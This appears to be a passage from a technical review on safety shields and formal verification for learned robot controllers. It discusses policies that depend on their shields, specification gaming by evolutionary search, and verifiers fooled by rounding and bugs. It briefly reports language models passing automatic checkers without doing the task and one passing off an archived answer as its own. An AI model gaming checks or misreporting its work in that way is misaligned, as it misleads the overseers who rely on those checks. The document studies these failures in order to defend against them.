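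If a finished policy outputs only a single action, the shield cannot mask unsafe actions, but it can still replace the action or project it onto the set of safe actions. If the policy scores every action, the shield can choose the highest-scoring safe one, as Alshiekh and colleagues propose.

### What a policy learns behind a shield

Shielding can hide the difference between a good policy and a useless one. Without a shield, a network that outputs +1 in every state drives the cart into the wall during the ninth step. With a shield that accounts for gusts and replaces unsafe actions with full braking, the same network accelerates whenever the cart could still stop afterwards and brakes otherwise. This is the sensible policy from the first section, and it earns the same fitness as a network that has learned when to brake.

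A mutation that destroys a shielded network's ability to brake does not change the network's fitness, so the damaged network is as likely to reproduce as an intact one.

Reinforcement learning has a related problem. If the shield turns both 0 and +1 into −2, all three proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so the critic gets no signal to rate the unsafe ones lower. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found that SAC, a standard algorithm, learned to overvalue unsafe actions in this way. When they removed the filter after training, SAC's policies collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had also kept the robots out of near-collision states, so the policies had not been trained to recover from them.

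Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that such dependence is not a problem if the shield stays on. The formal guarantee does hold in that case, but a policy that depends on its shield provides no backup if the shield's computer fails or its model is wrong. A shield that intervenes often can also cause *chattering*, in which the policy repeatedly pushes the system towards the limit and the shield pushes it back.

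Training without the shield and adding it only at deployment also causes problems. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone experiments, a policy trained that way followed its path poorly when the shield interfered. *FAITH* (2026), which uses a learned filter, also reports lower task performance when the policy trains without it. The better approach is to train with the shield while discouraging the policy from relying on it.

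### Counting interventions, and testing without the shield

A simple remedy is to subtract a penalty from the fitness for every correction:

$$F = J - \beta \sum_t \lVert a_t - \bar a_t\rVert^2,$$

where J is the reward, a_t the proposed action, ā_t the action that ran and β the weight of the penalty. Starting from rest without gusts, the network that always outputs +1 needs four corrections in twelve decisions. Each changes the action by 3 m/s², so its penalty is 36β. A network that makes the same moves by itself has a penalty of zero and now ranks higher.

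Penalizing the squared size of the correction, unlike counting interventions, distinguishes braking slightly late from accelerating fully towards the wall. This penalty worked best in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiments, but in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, a constant penalty was enough to improve the reward and reduce interventions. A large β could teach the policy to keep the cart still, since a cart that never moves needs no corrections.

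*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested whether policies trained behind a filter remain safer after it is removed. Policies fine-tuned without a filter had 2.29 collisions per kilometre during fine-tuning when they kept their original reward, and 0.96 when they were given a reward designed to discourage unsafe actions. Fine-tuning behind a filter, with a penalty for interventions, reduced later collisions as much as the redesigned reward did, but avoided the collisions during fine-tuning.

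A penalty does not guarantee that unsafe proposals disappear, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training. An engineer can measure how much each elite still depends on the shield by rerunning it in simulation with the shield off. The engineer can then use the crash rate to break ties between candidates or set a maximum crash rate for selection. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests starting training with a shield and gradually lifting it as the policy becomes safer.

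All of these experiments used reinforcement learning. A penalty should also work in an evolutionary search, because it directly changes which candidates survive, but the experiments do not show how large the penalty must be or how much it would reduce performance.

Some researchers try to make the shield unnecessary. Yang and colleagues combine a filter during training with a reward for respecting the barrier. After training, their humanoid robot climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues train the policy only on the actions that were executed. They also teach it to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states, because filtered training runs rarely come close to a collision.

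They prove how errors in this imitation affect safety for robots whose velocity the policy controls directly. Let ν be the largest amount by which the policy's actions violate the filter's condition. If the robot starts safe, then

$$h \ge -\frac{\nu}{\alpha}$$

at every later step, so small errors do not accumulate. With α = 2 per second and a safety margin of 0.1 m, the policy can violate the condition by up to 0.2 m/s without a collision. The difficulty is proving that ν stays below this limit in every state the robot can reach. A low training error shows it only on average, over the states used in training.

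In tests, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, 300 in each of six settings. By the formula for clean runs, this puts the collision rate in each setting below about 1.5% at 99% confidence. The result is strong evidence that the policies learned to avoid collisions, but it doesn't justify removing a shield that enforces a hard constraint. Policies that could observe the whole scene did worse, colliding in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

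### When no safe action is left

A shield can fail when constraints conflict, even if each can be satisfied alone. When the cart is 5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 4 m/s, the wall constraint requires braking at about 0.94 m/s² or harder. If another cart follows closely, braking harder than 0.5 m/s² might cause a collision from behind, so no braking rate would satisfy both constraints.

Calling a function h a barrier does not prove that a safe action always exists, and a filter based on h can still allow collisions in crowded scenes. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) tested navigation among 20 obstacles. A barrier-function filter reduced collisions from 19.4% to 10.8% for an ordinary policy, and from 15.6% to 9.8% for a policy trained with a barrier-based reward. The paper attributes the remaining collisions to conflicting constraints under limited acceleration, and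 to the gap between continuous theory and digital control.

The remedy is to prove *recursive feasibility*, which means that from every state the shield accepts, at least one available action satisfies all constraints and actuator limits and leads to another accepted state. The cart's stopping rule has this property when the wall is the only obstacle. With a second cart behind it, the definition of the safe set must also account for that cart's distance and speed, so that the first cart slows down before the constraints conflict. The engineer must also check that every run starts inside this set.

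Many filters use slack variables instead, which let the optimizer violate a constraint for a large penalty. Gadipudi and colleagues need them for robots controlled by acceleration, because a robot coasting towards an obstacle may have no action that satisfies the filter's condition. Slack ensures the filter always returns an answer, but the hard constraint becomes a soft one whenever the slack is used.

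Other people can also make a collision unavoidable, for example by driving into a stationary robot. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the requirement to *passive* or *legal* safety, under which the controller is not at fault for inevitable violations caused by others.

### Late answers, uncertain readings and wrong models

The system keeps moving while the shield checks an action, so a correct answer can arrive too late. A cart at 4 m/s moves 0.4 m during a 0.1 s check. If the shield approved an acceleration of −1 m/s² for the cart at 5 m, the cart will now stop at 10.34 m. The shield should therefore check the action from the state predicted for when the action will take effect. It also needs a default ready in case the calculation misses its deadline, such as full braking or the remainder of the last verified plan.

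A shield's computation can grow quickly. In Gadipudi and colleagues' central filter, the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of robots. Three robots form 3 pairs, and twenty form 190. With twenty robots, each filter calculation took 16.9 ms, a third of the time between decisions, while the learned policy needed 0.6 ms per robot.

Uncertain sensor readings require wider safety margins. Suppose the cart's sensors report 5 m and 4 m/s, but each value may be off by 0.1. In the worst case, the cart is at 5.1 m and moving at 4.1 m/s. An acceleration of −1 would then give a stopping point of 10.27 m, so only full braking remains safe among the four actions. A shield can handle such errors by checking every state consistent with the readings, but the proof then assumes that the error never exceeds 0.1. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the perception system must also be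 verified to stay within such bounds. For a camera that detects pedestrians, this may be harder than verifying the shield.

The shield's model can also be wrong, as in the table at the start of this section. The model there ignores gusts, so the shield allows an acceleration of −1 m/s². A steady forward push of 0.1 m/s² moves the stopping point after that action to 10.20 m, so the cart hits the wall even if it brakes fully from then on. A shield that accounted for gusts would have blocked every acceleration above about −1.2 m/s².

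Adding a bounded disturbance to the model fixes this case if the bound is large enough. Engineers can compare the model with recorded data before deployment and keep checking it with a monitor afterwards. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, also concludes that formal checks can give strong guarantees, but only when their criteria, state estimates and assumptions about motion are accurate.

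The shield described by Alshiekh and colleagues allows every action once the plant behaves in a way the model excludes. The shield is computed from a game that the controller wins automatically after such a mismatch, because the guarantee covers only plants that match the model. If the water tank springs a leak that drains it faster than the model permits, the shield stops restricting the valve just when the tank is in danger of running dry. An engineer should therefore add a separate response to mismatches, such as an alarm and a fallback that does not rely on the broken assumption.

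## What a proof of safety leaves out

A proof of safety depends on its assumptions, and even a one-line rule contains several. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car approaching a stop sign at position m. The car is at position x with speed v. It can accelerate at A or brake at b, and it chooses again at least every ε seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

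$$2b(m-x)\ \ge\ v^2+(A+b)(A\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon v).$$

A theorem prover can establish that a car never passes the sign if it starts with enough room to stop and follows this rule. With v = 3 m/s, A = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s, the car must be at least 4.69 m from the sign to accelerate safely. If worn brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², it must be at least 5.71 m away, so a car that accelerates for 0.5 s from 5 m away and then brakes will stop 0.71 m past the sign. The theorem is still true, but it assumes that the car can brake at 2 m/s².

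The safety proof also assumes that sensors supply x, v and m, that the computer decides within ε seconds, that "never pass the sign" is the right rule, and that the prover has no bugs.

### When the model is wrong

A proof that allows for a bounded disturbance, like the cart's gusts of up to 0.1 m/s², also covers any modelling error whose effect on acceleration stays within that bound. The bound usually comes from measurements. Suppose an engineer tests the brakes 20 times and takes the weakest result as the limit. If the next stop happens under the same conditions, each of the 21 stops is equally likely to be the weakest, so the chance that the next one falls below the limit is 1/21, or about 5%. Reducing that chance to one in a million would take about a million tests. Engineers therefore add a margin based on what they know about brakes, and the "worst case" in the proof depends on that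 judgement. VELM has the same weakness because it sets its error margin to the largest mismatch in its data. Further training can make the problem worse, because a changed policy may visit states that nobody has measured.

Widening the bound doesn't help when the model leaves out part of the machine. If the cart's brakes take 0.2 s to engage, a cart moving at 4 m/s travels 0.8 m before they do, and during that time its acceleration differs from the model's by 2 m/s², twenty times the gust limit. Raising the limit to 2 m/s² would cover the delay, but the model would then allow a gust to cancel the brakes indefinitely, and no controller could be proved safe. The engineer has to add the delay to the model instead.

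Such errors occur in practice. The evolved residual policies for a quadrotor all passed verification in simulation, but the one researchers flew on the real drone crashed.

A run-time monitor can detect a wrong model, but the system then has to respond. Fulton and colleagues suggest that the system should work out why its prediction was wrong, build a better model and derive new control logic with a new proof. They tried the first part in the video game Road Runner, where a bird must avoid a car and a coyote. Their program knew which actions were available but had to learn their effects. The safety constraints it derived from what it learned worked far better than constraints based on prior assumptions. They call these experiments exploratory, and a real machine would still need a safe way to stop while it learns.

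### Obeying the rule and defeating its purpose

The cart's rule from the first section was

$$\mathbf{G}\,(p < 10)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{\le 12}\,(p \ge 9).$$

Suppose a controller starts from rest, accelerates at +1 m/s² for seven steps and commands −2 m/s² from then on. Without disturbance, the cart reaches 9.125 m after ten steps, which satisfies the second condition, and never passes 9.19 m, which satisfies the first. It then rolls backwards, passing its starting point at 6 m/s, 3.3 seconds after the tenth step. A verifier would correctly approve this run, but it would be unacceptable to anyone who wanted the cart delivered to the dock.

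The rule should have required the cart to arrive and stay:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(0 \le p < 10)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{\le 12}\,\mathbf{G}\,(p \ge 9 \wedge |v| \le 0.2).$$

Evolutionary search is good at finding gaps between what a fitness function measures and what its designer wants. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) describes Karl Sims' early attempts to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. Sims rewarded forward motion, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that moved forward by falling over or somersaulting instead of walking.

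Lehman distinguishes this from a negative side effect, where the controller achieves its goal but causes damage that the fitness function ignores. His example, borrowed from earlier work, is a robot that knocks over an expensive vase on its way to its destination. He considers it unrealistic to list every such harm in advance. He also points out that simulations in evolutionary robotics usually contain only walls and the objects needed for the task. A robot can't break a vase that isn't in the simulation, so even a very long search won't reveal that a rule about vases is missing.

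The practical remedy is to test the formula before the controller. An engineer can collect runs that people judge good or bad and check whether the formula classifies them the same way. The reversing cart, for example, is a bad run that the first formula accepts and the second rejects. Lehman suggests adding possible failures to the simulation.

These checks matter even more when a model writes the rule. In Wan and colleagues' Code-as-Monitor, a multimodal model writes the code that monitors a robot for violations. The system tests whether this code runs, but not whether it expresses what the task requires.

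### Why "no collision" is hard to define for camera images

The stop-sign rule depends on the sign's position m, but a camera supplies only brightness values. The rule takes one inequality to state in terms of distance. Stating it directly for images would require defining the set of all images in which the sign is less than 4.69 metres away, and nobody has a usable formula for that set. Snow, dusk or a branch in front of the sign can change thousands of pixels without moving the sign, while a distant pedestrian may occupy only a few dozen.

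Network verifiers instead prove that a network's output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This covers slight camera noise in one photograph of a road sign, but not the same sign in snow. Fulton and colleagues observe that work on verifying vision networks had concentrated on this kind of robustness, while most of the properties that matter for an autonomous system involve time. For example, a car has to keep track of a child who walks behind a parked van. The tools they knew of could reason about time, typically for models with 10 to 15 equations, or handle high-dimensional images, but not both.

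FOSSIL defines collisions by the positions of objects rather than by pixels. The policy receives the whole image, while a separate component finds the safety-relevant objects by comparing parts of the image with stored templates. A monitor then applies the proved rule to the positions of those objects. In Road Runner, the monitor needs the positions of the car and the coyote, but not of the birdseed that earns points. The guarantee holds only if the template matching is correct, which FOSSIL does not ensure. Matching is also harder for real pedestrians, who vary far more than a game character does.

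Chou and colleagues extend a reachability calculation with a bound on a learned perception system's error. The bound holds with high probability, but only for situations close to the training data, so the result is no longer a worst-case guarantee.

Nakamura and colleagues train a classifier to recognize images of failure and a "world model" to predict how each action would change the scene. A reachability calculation on these predictions finds the states from which no action can prevent failure, and a filter keeps the robot out of them. The classifier's output replaces a written definition of failure, so the guarantee doesn't cover failures the classifier can't recognize. Lutkus and colleagues give conditions under which a barrier function for such a learned representation also protects the real system. One condition is that the learned dynamics match the real dynamics closely enough, which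 someone still has to show.

Recognizing failure in images is difficult even for large models. In a study that Wan and colleagues cite, leading multimodal models judging robot tasks made serious mistakes on cases that people found easy, such as accepting a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. For a rule about distance, a sensor that measures distance directly is a safer basis for a proof than images.

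### When the verifier accepts a false claim

Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first and then 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Starting with 100 and adding 0.4 twice gives 100, because each addition produces 100.4, which rounds back to 100. A neural network adds up thousands of numbers, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders.

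Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's claims. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, to certify that no sufficiently small change to an image would alter a network's classification. They then tested 64 certified images with five standard software routines for computing the network's output. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a change within the permitted size that did alter the classification. With the same images and weights, the number of failures ranged from 8 of 64 to 32 of 64, depending on the routine.

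Many verifiers correctly bound the output of an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that more careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve this problem. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the rounding. One classified 98% of test digits correctly at one numerical precision and 0.1% at another. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected all of the hidden behaviours.

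These networks were designed to deceive, so the result does not show how often ordinary policies have the problem. An engineer could require a safety margin much larger than the expected rounding error, but Jia and Rinard warn that a network can amplify the error, so even a large margin is no guarantee unless the error has been bounded.

The best remedy is to make the deployed network always use the same precision and order of operations, so that a verifier can follow the same steps. Whole-number arithmetic makes this easier because the order of additions doesn't matter, provided that no number gets too large to store. ReachECO's controllers avoid the problem in a similar way, since they run as the same digital circuits that the verifier checked.

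Verifiers also have ordinary programming errors, which are hard to detect because a false proof looks suspicious only to someone who knows a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misbehave on particular inputs and kept the 206 violations that strong automated attacks failed to find. If a verifier reports that one of the violated properties holds, it must be wrong.

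α,β-CROWN accepted 10 of the 20 false properties for networks with average-pooling layers, which average the values in a small window that slides across the image. The cause was a software library that assumed the window always moves by exactly its own width. NeuralSAT used the same library and accepted the same ten false properties. The developers have since fixed the error.

The 2023 version of Marabou accepted 29 of 38 false properties for tanh networks and small vision transformers, and the exact cause is unknown. None of the tested tools accepted a false property for the ordinary ReLU networks without pooling, which are the closest to most of the control policies described so far.

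The shared library matters because competitions have often judged answers by comparing them across tools, and two tools with the same faulty component can agree on a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) therefore included a version of SoundnessBench in which every property is false.

### Making the verifier show its work

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature network verifier as too large and complex to verify directly. The verifier can instead write out a proof that a much simpler program can check.

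For the small network from the section on single decisions, where y is the distance between two inputs from 0 to 1, the proof of y ≤ 1.5 has two cases. For x₁ ≥ x₂, it lists three facts to add together:

$$y = x_1-x_2,\qquad x_1\le 1,\qquad -x_2\le 0 .$$

Their sum is y ≤ 1, which settles this case. In a larger proof, the verifier also gives the number by which to multiply each fact. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the facts or the numbers.

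*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that produces proofs in a standard format, and a separate program checks them with exact arithmetic. Over 99% of the proofs passed. The verifier gave one unsound answer, and its proof record showed which steps might have caused it. An ordinary verifier would have returned only the wrong answer.

Proofs can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing steps that the conclusion does not depend on. The best one reduced the average proof size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and usually added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

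The proof checker can also be unreliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect both the proof and the check. PICID's checker avoids this problem, but it has not been formally proved correct. PICID also supports only ReLU networks, and its proofs do not cover the preprocessing that turns the network and rule into equations. Even a correct proof of this kind assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, so the engineer must still account for rounding in the deployed version.

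### What happens when a search selects for passing the check

Trying more candidates does not weaken a sound verifier's proofs, but it gives a verifier with a bug more chances to accept an unsafe controller. Suppose a search produces 50,000 candidates, of which 10 are safe and provable and the rest are unsafe. If the verifier wrongly accepts one unsafe candidate in a thousand, it will approve the 10 safe candidates and about 50 unsafe ones, so about five out of six certified controllers will be unsafe.

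Selection can make a verifier bug more harmful, because candidates that pass become parents and their children inherit whatever feature triggered the bug. If a search used the faulty version of α,β-CROWN and could change its networks' pooling layers, networks that triggered the error might pass even if they were unsafe, and could take over the population.

Researchers have observed several parts of this process separately. Sims' creatures exploited a fitness function, and Lehman reports that nearly everyone in the field has seen similar cases. In the spacecraft experiments, some certified designs lost their advantage under a more accurate model, and a language model returned an archived answer as its own. Wan and colleagues cite experiments in which language models trained against an automatic checker learned to pass it without doing the reasoning task. The studies of floating-point errors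 and planted counterexamples show that real verifiers accept false claims.

None of these cases involves an evolutionary search finding and exploiting a bug in a formal verifier. That risk is inferred, and the inference is stronger for some types of error than for others. A mistake like the one in the pooling layer affects many networks, so a search could plausibly run into it. Rounding errors matter only when a network is extremely close to violating the rule, so random mutations should rarely benefit from them. Ranking candidates by how far they are from violating the rule would push the search further away from rounding errors, but it would not help against a bug that makes the verifier overstate that distance.

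The simplest protection is to check the final candidates with a second verifier that the search never used. If its errors are equally rare and independent of the first verifier's, the expected number of false approvals falls from 50 to 0.05, or about one bad candidate in every twenty searches. This works only if the two tools share no faulty code. NeuralSAT, for example, would have repeated α,β-CROWN's mistakes. A proof that a separate program can check is better, and the engineer needs one only for the controller that will be deployed. An engineer can also add controllers with known violations to each generation and stop the search if one of them passes verification.

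Wan and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a policy has improved or has only learned to satisfy its checker. Score an early and a late version of the policy with the checker used in training, then with a panel of checkers that training never used, and compute

$$\frac{\text{gain according to the panel}}{\text{gain according to the training checker}}.$$

If the success rate rises from 40% to 80% under the training checker but from 40% to 50% under the panel, the ratio of the panel's gain to the checker's is 0.25, so only a quarter of the improvement appears under the panel. Researchers could compare the first and last elites of an evolutionary search in the same way.

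Evolutionary search can also help find the errors. Lehman suggests using quality diversity methods, which evolve a diverse collection of solutions, to generate unusual test scenarios and expose rare failures.

### Which gaps grow with larger robot policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot based on camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink". VLA policies are hard to verify partly because they are far larger than the networks in the closed-loop verification competition, which have at most about a thousand neurons.

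The rules get harder to write because each new instruction can require its own definition of success and list of harms. Simulated benchmarks usually define success by the final positions of objects, but Wan and colleagues note that a run can meet such a definition exactly and still fail the task. They also report that, across benchmarks that measure success and safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

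The perception gap also grows on real hardware, because a simulator records a cup's exact position, while a real robot has to estimate it from images. SafeManip, for example, checks temporal-logic safety rules for robot manipulation using the simulator's record of the scene, and leaves the perception needed for real hardware to future work.

Researchers therefore often use a learned model as the judge, which introduces a new source of error. One common safeguard is *conformal prediction*. Suppose a failure detector gives each run a score that is higher when failure is more likely. The engineer collects successful runs that the detector has not seen and sets the alarm threshold so that only about 5% of them score above it. The same false-alarm rate then applies to later successful runs if they come from the same distribution. This guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.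 Training the policy to avoid alarms also changes the distribution, so the 5% rate may no longer hold. Wan and colleagues report that nobody has yet built a shared benchmark for how easily policies can exploit learned robot verifiers.

The physical model doesn't have to become more complex as the policy grows, because a robot arm has the same braking distance whichever network controls it. In work the survey describes, Thumm and Althoff trained a manipulation policy behind a safety layer that allows an action only if the arm can stop before a person could come within its range. As with other shields, the policy's size does not affect the proof. But the proof depends on knowing where the person is and how fast people can move. It also covers only collisions, so it doesn't rule out other hazards, such as the robot putting a metal bowl in a microwave.
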